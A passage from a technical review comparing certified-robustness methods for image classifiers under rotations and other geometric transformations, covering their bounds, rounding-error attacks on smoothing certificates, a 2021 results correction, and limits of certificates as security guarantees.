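If D = 0, then 1/M = σ₁ and we get the usual formula. With σ₁ = 0.25 and σ₂ = 0.1, raising D from 0 to 0.3 increases M from 4 to 5, which makes the radius a fifth smaller for the same vote shares.

For rotations, D also captures the effect of resampling twice, to the extent that the surrogate reproduces that effect. Calculating D exactly would take a lot of computation, so Hao and colleagues search for it numerically. The search may stop below the true maximum, which would make the radius too large.

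The bigger question is whether the surrogate matches the real transformation, since an attacker will use the real one. Hao and colleagues prove that if the two outputs always differ by less than ε in Euclidean length, the true radius is larger than

r(1 − Aε),

where A depends on the surrogate's layers and not on the classifier. If A = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, the radius shrinks by a fifth. At ε = 2 nothing remains. For scale, an error of five brightness steps (out of 255) in every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 1.1.

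The theorem assumes that the error bound ε holds, but the experiments don't establish it. Hao and colleagues train the surrogate to make the average pixel error small on randomly transformed images, which doesn't limit the error for any other image or parameter. They state that their results include the correction for ε, but they don't report ε or A or explain how they obtained them. They also write that the effect of the error is negligible in practice.

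GSmooth's proof therefore covers the surrogate, except for the step that finds D by numerical search. For the real transformation, its guarantee depends on an unreported number and is heuristic without it. Developers could make the guarantee distributional by testing ε on fresh images, as DistSPT^D does with E. To make it hold for each test image, they would have to bound the surrogate's error over the whole attack range, for example with interval analysis.

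The reported certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 44.6% for zoom blur with a parameter of up to 0.5, a transformation that none of the earlier methods in the comparison could certify. For rotations of up to 10°, it is 65.6%, slightly below that of TSS. Hao and colleagues also tested the smoothed classifier with a gradient-based attack that accounts for its randomness. For seven transformations, accuracy under attack was 0.5 to 5.3 percentage points above the certified accuracy. This is reassuring, because accuracy below the certified level would have refuted the certificates, but it doesn't give a bound on ε.

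Korzh and colleagues list GSmooth's certified accuracy for Gaussian blur on CIFAR-10 as zero, while Hao and colleagues report 67.4%. The choice of test images can't explain such a large gap, so the settings or implementations probably differ.

### CC-Cert: a random transformation in place of the worst one

*CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) certifies an ordinary network without smoothing's majority vote. It bounds the probability that a random transformation from the allowed range changes the network's answer for a known image.

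The method compares the class probabilities before and after the transformation. Let d be half the gap between the two most probable classes on the original image, and let Z be the largest change in any class probability. If Z is less than d, the predicted class stays the same, because its probability falls by less than half the gap and no other class's probability rises by as much as half the gap. If the top two probabilities are 0.80 and 0.10, d is 0.35.

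It remains to bound the chance that Z reaches d. For any positive number t, the Chernoff-Cramér inequality gives

P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[e^{tZ}] / e^{td}.

The right-hand side can be very small if Z nearly always stays well below d. Pautov and colleagues estimate the average E[e^{tZ}] from 200 random transformations and pick the t that gives the smallest bound. They repeat this 30 times, keep the largest of the 30 results and divide it by 0.9 for safety. An image counts as certified if the network classifies it correctly and the final bound is below a chosen threshold.

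On CIFAR-10, for rotations of up to 10°, a network without special training was certified for 64.6% of the images at a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ and 71.0% at 10⁻⁴. It classified 73.4% of the images correctly at every rotation in a grid that Pautov and colleagues tested.

Interpolation error does not affect CC-Cert, which rotates the original image once and gives the result to the network, as happens when an attacker sends a rotated image. CC-Cert still needs the original, because d and Z compare the transformed image with it.

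### What a random transformation leaves open

A failure probability of 10⁻⁴ over a range of 20° could mean that the network is wrong in a band 0.002° wide. Random camera shake will almost never hit this band, but an attacker can search for it. Even 10,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of hitting it at least once.

CC-Cert fixes the image and treats the angle as random, whereas in DistSPT^D the image is random and the attacker chooses the angle.

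The guarantee also depends on how the random angles are distributed. Suppose a certificate gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ when all angles between −10° and 10° are equally likely, but real photographs tilt by at most 1°. Angles in this narrow range are then ten times as likely as under the certificate's distribution, so the failure probability could rise to 10⁻³.

If the network's outputs could change only slowly with the angle, a small failure probability would rule out failure at every angle. Suppose that Z can change by at most 1 per degree and that d = 0.35. If the network failed at some angle, Z would be at least 0.25 across a neighbouring band 0.1° wide, or 0.5% of the range. Showing that Z reaches 0.25 with a probability below 0.5% would therefore exclude every failure. TSS uses a limit like this on how fast the pixels change, while CC-Cert has none. Pautov and colleagues leave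 the worst case to future work.

Thresholds as small as 10⁻¹⁰ are also a problem because the method uses only 6,000 random transformations per image. If none of them changes the answer, a Clopper-Pearson bound with 99.9% confidence shows only that the failure probability is below about 0.12%. Pautov and colleagues get a tighter bound because they use the size of Z as well as the number of failures. Their theorem puts the chance of an underestimate below one in a billion, but it assumes that e^{tZ} varies by about as much as its average.

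Rare, large failures break this assumption. Suppose that Z is at most 0.05 at every angle except in a band covering 10⁻⁴ of the range, where it is 1. There is about a 55% chance that all 6,000 samples miss the band. The method then uses only small values of Z and returns a bound below 10⁻¹⁰, a million times too low. This error can't be detected from the samples, because none of them fall in the band.

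One result in the paper may show this effect. For scaling combined with brightness changes on CIFAR-10, 10.4% of the images were certified at 10⁻¹⁰, but only 10.2% survived the grid search, a difference of one image out of 500. That image would have to fail at a grid point but at fewer than one in ten billion random settings, which is possible but unlikely.

The CC-Cert guarantee is therefore statistical, both because it covers only random transformations and because its failure probability is an estimate that depends on an untested assumption. The bound is still used in *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026), which applies it to compressed networks.

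### Smoothing and geometry in 2026

Some recent papers combine smoothing with rotations or changes of viewpoint but do not certify a range of angles. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) takes a vote over artificial views of the object in a radar image. With the same number of classifier evaluations, it resisted attacks better than pixel-noise smoothing and improved accuracy on unaltered images. These attack results support only a heuristic defence. Certifying a change of viewpoint would also require a bound on the difference between an artificial view and a real one, the same problem GSmooth has with its surrogate.

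*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) studies geometric changes to images, but its smoothing certificates cover changes to a network's internal representation and to the list of concepts it recognises, such as the features of a bird. A certified radius for these changes does not give a range of rotation angles unless we also know how far a rotation can move the internal representation.

In the "MNIST rotation" task of *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026), a network estimates the angle of a rotated digit. The certificate limits how much this estimate can change when an attacker alters the pixels, but it does not address an attacker who rotates the digit. In the simplest version, if the estimates for noisy copies have a standard deviation of 5° and the pixel noise is 0.5, a pixel change of length 0.63 can move the smoothed estimate by at most about 10°.

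### The four answers

Three of the four main methods report results for CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°: 91.8% for DeformRS, 65.6% for GSmooth and 64.6% for CC-Cert at its strictest threshold. This order is weak evidence of which classifier is safest, because the figures cover different attacks. All four certificates require the original image.

| Method | Who can use the certified classifier | Error it bounds | Proof or estimate | What the probability ranges over |
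|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeformRS | Only someone with the original | None, since it resamples the original once | Proof, with sampled votes | The random draws in the vote |
| General Lipschitz | Anyone who receives the image | Change in the vote under resolvable transformations; no interpolation error | Proof where a formula exists, otherwise a numerical estimate | The random draws in the vote |
| GSmooth | Anyone who receives the image | The surrogate's failure to compose, and its difference from the real transformation | Numerical search for the first, assumption for the second | The random draws in the vote |
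| CC-Cert | Anyone who receives the image | Change in the class probabilities | Estimate that assumes a well-behaved distribution | The transformation, and the samples used for the estimate |

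## Choosing among the guarantees: strength, tightness, cost and ways to fail

MNIST is the only dataset on which Fischer and colleagues tested all four of their methods, so it is the best place to compare them. The table gives their results for rotation.

| Method | What it promises | To whom | When the error is bounded | Attack range | Share certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
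| BaseSPT | The answer will probably stay the same | An operator who needs no proof | Never | ±30° | None (99% correct under attack) | 1 |
| DistSPT^D | The original has the same class, if E covers it | The receiver of an image from the calibrated population | Once, before release | ±90° | 85% at 30° | 22 |
| DistSPT^x | Average accuracy under attack | A developer or buyer | Once for each test image | ±50° | 90% at 30° | 74 |
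| IndivSPT | The original has the same class | The receiver of any image | For every image received | ±10° | 81% at 10° | 25 |

The 99% for BaseSPT isn't comparable with the other shares, because it is the share of correct answers under one attack. The two DistSPT rows differ in attack range and network. The IndivSPT share counts answers that provably match the answer for the original image, even if both are wrong. The run times come from the same computer, but BaseSPT evaluates the network 1,000 times per image and the other methods about two million times.

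The fairest comparison is between DistSPT^D and IndivSPT on received images, because both used the same network, number of copies and E of 0.45, though slightly different pixel noise. DistSPT^D certified 91 of 100 digits for the wider range of ±30°. The gap may be larger than it looks, because the 2021 text doesn't make clear whether IndivSPT's 81% is a share of all attacked images or of the 82% that the classifier got right. In the second case, IndivSPT certified only about 66% of all images.

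### Why a weaker promise allows a smaller error bound

The methods differ mainly in how many images E has to cover. It must cover one known image for DistSPT^x and nearly every image in the population for DistSPT^D. For IndivSPT, it must cover every original that could have produced the received image, plus some impossible ones that the algorithm fails to rule out.

On CIFAR-10 with pixel noise of 0.20, the average DistSPT^x bound of 0.34 requires about 95.5% of the noisy copies to agree, before any allowance for sampling. The DistSPT^D bound of 0.55 would require 99.7%. Raising the noise to 0.30, as Fischer and colleagues did for DistSPT^D, lowers that requirement to 96.7%, but the network then has to recognise pictures with 50% more noise. The network trained for the higher noise was also less accurate on unaltered pictures.

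IndivSPT's drawback is instead a narrower attack range. On MNIST it kept E at 0.45, but for rotations of up to 10° rather than 90°. On large photographs, E rises to about 40, far more than any inner vote can tolerate.

### Screening a product before release

A developer or regulator who tests a classifier has the original images, so they don't need a bound that works without them and can use DistSPT^x. For rotations, TSS, the method of Li and colleagues that certifies a grid of sampled angles, is a better choice because it has higher certified accuracy in every comparison.

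It also helps to run an attack, which gives an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. On ImageNet, TSS had a certified accuracy of 30.4% and an accuracy of 37.8% under the strongest attacks tried, so its accuracy under the worst rotation lies between these two numbers, apart from sampling error.

Certifying 1,000 test images with DistSPT^x takes about 21 hours on MNIST. On ImageNet, with 200 angles per image, it takes about five and a half days, even with a 128-thread server to bound the errors. With a sample of this size, a small difference in certified accuracy, such as 22% versus 19%, could still be due to chance.

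The score also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it no longer holds if the company ships the base network without the votes to save time.

### Certifying each image in operation

A deployed system doesn't have the original images, so the choice is between DistSPT^D and IndivSPT. For example, a website may accept photographs that users have rotated in an editing program. DistSPT^D is enough if the angle is the only thing a user might choose maliciously. If users can also search for an image whose error exceeds E, or if the mix of images changes over time, only IndivSPT's guarantee still holds. But IndivSPT's published image results are for handwritten digits, so an operator who handles photographs has to accept DistSPT^D's weaker guarantee or have no guarantee.

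DistSPT^D takes about 100 seconds per ImageNet photograph, so one computer can process about 860 a day. More computers would speed this up because, as Cullen and colleagues point out, sampled votes are easy to split between machines.

The operator also needs a plan for images without a certificate, such as sending them to a person. With q_E = 0.99 and rotations of up to 30°, up to half of the photographs in Restricted ImageNet and up to 94% in full ImageNet could lack a certificate. Formally, the certified images are protected only against random rotations, because the test of E sampled the attack angles.

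### Hardening a system that needs no proof

BaseSPT is the best choice of the four if nobody will rely on a certificate. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under attack from 56% to 76% with a ready-made network. The network that Fischer and colleagues trained for certificates classified only 38% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, so getting a proof would mean losing half of the accuracy.

BaseSPT can also run faster than in the published tests, which used 1,000 copies per image. A class with 70% of the votes has well under a 1% chance of losing its majority in a sample of 50. Making the copies takes most of the time, so using 50 should cut the time per ImageNet image from 5.4 seconds to about 0.3.

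For shifts, the network probably needs extra training first. The operator should also test the system with attacks on the vote, not only on the base classifier.

### The 2021 correction

In the NeurIPS 2020 version of their paper, Fischer and colleagues reported a provable accuracy of 73% on Restricted ImageNet for rotations of up to 30° as a main result. The TSS team, in particular Maurice Weber and Linyi Li, then pointed out a bug in the code. Fischer and colleagues fixed it and published new results for DistSPT and IndivSPT in 2021, without describing the bug. Their main result is now 50%, but the theorems didn't change.

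| Restricted ImageNet | 2020 | 2021, old E | 2021, larger E |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| q_E | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Base classifier, unaltered images | 84% | 78% | 78% |
| Noisy copies per angle | 2,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Pixel noise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Smoothed classifier correct, any radius | 73% | 74% | 64% |
| Lower quartile of the radii | 12.15° | 30° | 30° |
| Correct and certified at 30° | 37–55% (calculated) | 61% | 50% |

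The 73% and the 50% measure different things. The 73% was the share of images the smoothed classifier got right, whatever their radius, and a quarter of the radii were 12.15° or less. If the percentiles cover only correctly classified images, which fits the 2021 figures, between 37% and 55% of all images were correct and certified at 30°. The 73% therefore overstated the protection at 30°, even leaving the bug aside. The corresponding share in the new results is 64% at the same q_E.

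We can't tell how much of the remaining difference comes from the bug, because the network, the number of copies, the noise and the way the failure probabilities add up also changed. In addition, the old E covered 97% of images instead of the 99% claimed.

The other datasets have the same problem. On CIFAR-10 with 50 outer copies, the smoothed classifier's accuracy fell from 54% to 31%, but the base classifier's also fell, from 72% to 56%. On MNIST, the smoothed classifier's accuracy fell from 97% to 89%, and the time per image rose from less than 3 seconds to 22. The old MNIST test used only 200 noisy copies per angle, compared with 10,000 in the new one, and all 200 had to agree to reach its E of 0.55.

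A proof about a procedure doesn't guarantee that a program implements the procedure correctly. Cullen and colleagues recommend shared, open code for certification, with checks on both the code and the proofs. They cite OpenDP, a project that does this for privacy software.

### Rounding errors in smoothing certificates

Even a program without bugs can issue a false certificate, because the theorems assume exact numbers and computers store only a limited number of digits. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, show how this can happen with a base classifier built to cause it.

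Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and a pixel has the value 0.824. Adding noise of 0.00317 gives 0.827, because rounding drops the last digits of the noise. Subtracting 0.824 gives 0.003, and adding it back gives 0.827 again. But if the pixel was black, the noisy value is 0.00317, and the same two steps give −0.821 and then 0.003 instead of 0.00317. The base classifier can therefore often detect whether the pixel was 0.824 before the noise, and change its output accordingly.

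Voráček and Hein tried this with ordinary computer arithmetic, using a pixel of brightness 210/255 and noise of 0.5. All 100,000 noisy copies passed the check, which gave a certified radius of 1.26. A black pixel is only 0.82 away, inside that radius, but 46% of its noisy copies passed, so the smoothed classifier gave the other answer.

The same trick works on whole images. Voráček and Hein constructed a two-class classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although each image has an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest company could use this classifier near a known test set and an ordinary network for all other images, so a certification agency would see excellent radii and normal behaviour.

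The attack requires a base classifier designed to exploit the standard procedure. For the ordinary networks that Voráček and Hein tested, the standard and repaired procedures gave almost the same results. With noise of 0.5, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 50.2% for both.

Their repair draws the noisy value directly from a list of whole brightness steps, using random integers and probabilities calculated with very high precision, instead of adding noise to a stored pixel value. The digits that revealed the original value therefore never reach the network. In the one-pixel example, the certified radius falls to 0.6, safely below 0.82.

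The repair adds almost no time if the system draws the noise once and reuses it for every image, taking 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.82. With fresh noise for each image, it takes 31.70 seconds. Reuse is fine for a fixed test set, but in operation an attacker who learns the noise could choose an image that exploits it.

DistSPT and IndivSPT both add pixel noise in the inner vote, so they need this repair too. The repair requires pixel values on a fixed grid, but the blur produces values between the brightness steps. Developers would have to round the blurred picture to a grid first and include this rounding in E.

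### Rounding errors in the radius

Models built in good faith can also have false certificates, if rounding makes the calculated radius slightly too large. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) search for adversarial examples between the true radius and the calculated one. They move an image straight towards the decision boundary, as far as the certificate allows, and then try thousands of neighbouring values.

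For linear classifiers that distinguish pairs of MNIST digits, the attack succeeded on up to 23% of images. The rate fell to at most 0.16% when Jin and colleagues required the true length of the change, rather than the rounded length the computer calculated, to be within the radius. They also report success rates of up to 21% against smoothed classifiers on MNIST, where sampling error alone should invalidate at most about 0.1% of the certificates.

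Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius doesn't reliably correct for rounding error, because the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier for which it reached about 1,000. Their fix rounds outwards at every step to get a range that is certain to contain the true radius, then uses the lower end. This reduced the attack's success on random linear classifiers to zero.

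The same approach would work for E, because interval analysis already computes E as a range. The approach doesn't make the noisy copies safe, so a smoothing certificate needs both repairs.

### Attacks outside the assumed range

Every certificate for a received image assumes that someone rotated a digital original with known software, by an angle within the attack range. A certificate for ±30° doesn't cover even a 5° tilt of the camera, because the sensor records the tilted scene directly and there is no upright digital original for the software to have rotated.

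An attacker who rotates a picture and also brightens one corner is outside the range too, unless E allows for the extra pixel change.

### Rotation combined with a shift

Separate certificates for rotations and shifts don't guarantee robustness to both at once. A classifier could be right on every rotated picture and every shifted one but wrong whenever an attacker does both. The combination is a stronger attack in practice. In grid searches by Engstrom and colleagues, adding shifts to rotations reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 25% to 3%.

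Smoothing over the angle and the shift together doesn't solve this because, as Fischer and colleagues note, the parameters don't add. Suppose we rotate a picture by 10°, shift it 5 pixels to the right, and then do both again. The second rotation also turns the first shift by 10°, so the picture ends up rotated by 20° but about 0.87 pixels from where a single 10-pixel shift would put it.

This mismatch is unrelated to resampling and too large to treat as part of the interpolation error. Moving a sharp, 100-pixel-long edge sideways by 0.87 pixels produces an ℓ2 difference of 8.7. Blurring would reduce this, but the inner votes on ImageNet are robust to a difference of at most 1.47.

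A proof may still be possible for rotation combined with a shift. Without a pixel grid, two such combinations in a row always equal a single rotation and shift, so the combination is resolvable in the sense of Li and colleagues. The proof would need its own radius formula and a bound on the resampling error.

For known originals, TSS could sample combinations of angles and shifts, but with 556 angles and 20 positions along each axis, it would have to certify 556 × 20 × 20 = 222,400 versions of each picture.

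### Whether certificates make a system secure

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. Their objections affect the four methods differently.

Cullen and colleagues' main objection is that a wrong answer, or an image that someone has already attacked, can have a certificate. This applies to DistSPT^D and IndivSPT, which certify images whose true class is unknown. It doesn't apply to the certified accuracy from DistSPT^x, which counts only correct answers, but that figure doesn't certify any new image. Cullen and colleagues conclude that only the absence of a certificate is reliable information. With IndivSPT, we learn little even from that, because an unattacked photograph can fail just by containing many medium tones.

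A second objection is that certificates help attackers by showing them where not to search. This matters most for pixel changes, where there are thousands of directions to try, whereas a rotation has only one parameter. An attacker who knows that a picture has a radius of 20° and that the range is ±30° can skip two thirds of the search, but the full search takes only minutes. Still, there is little reason to publish the radius for each image, and Cullen and colleagues advise showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

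They also object that certificates often measure the wrong kind of change, citing rotations and shifts as examples. Fischer and colleagues' methods address this for single transformations, but not for combinations. The distance measure also matters within a single transformation. Cullen and colleagues prove that a radius in one measure can cover much less in another. For shifts, a Euclidean radius of 1 pixel covers every combination of horizontal and vertical movement only up to 0.71 pixels along each axis.

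The standard test datasets may also not resemble the images that a product will process. This is a serious problem for both distributional methods, since q_E and certified accuracy are averages over a population. It affects IndivSPT less, because its certificates remain valid on unfamiliar images, although it may issue fewer of them.

The last objection is that users who hear "certified" may neglect other protection. Cullen and colleagues consider the reply that any improvement in robustness is useful, and answer that certificates presented as guarantees encourage complacency. For BaseSPT, this is a danger only if someone presents its radius as a certificate. For the other methods, it depends on whether users are told the conditions along with the result.

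A DistSPT^D certificate could read: "With 99% confidence, the original of this picture has the same class if someone rotated it by at most 30° with bilinear interpolation and it is not among the images (at most 1%) that our error bound misses." The operator may know which software rotated the picture, but neither the operator nor the user can tell from the picture whether the last condition holds.
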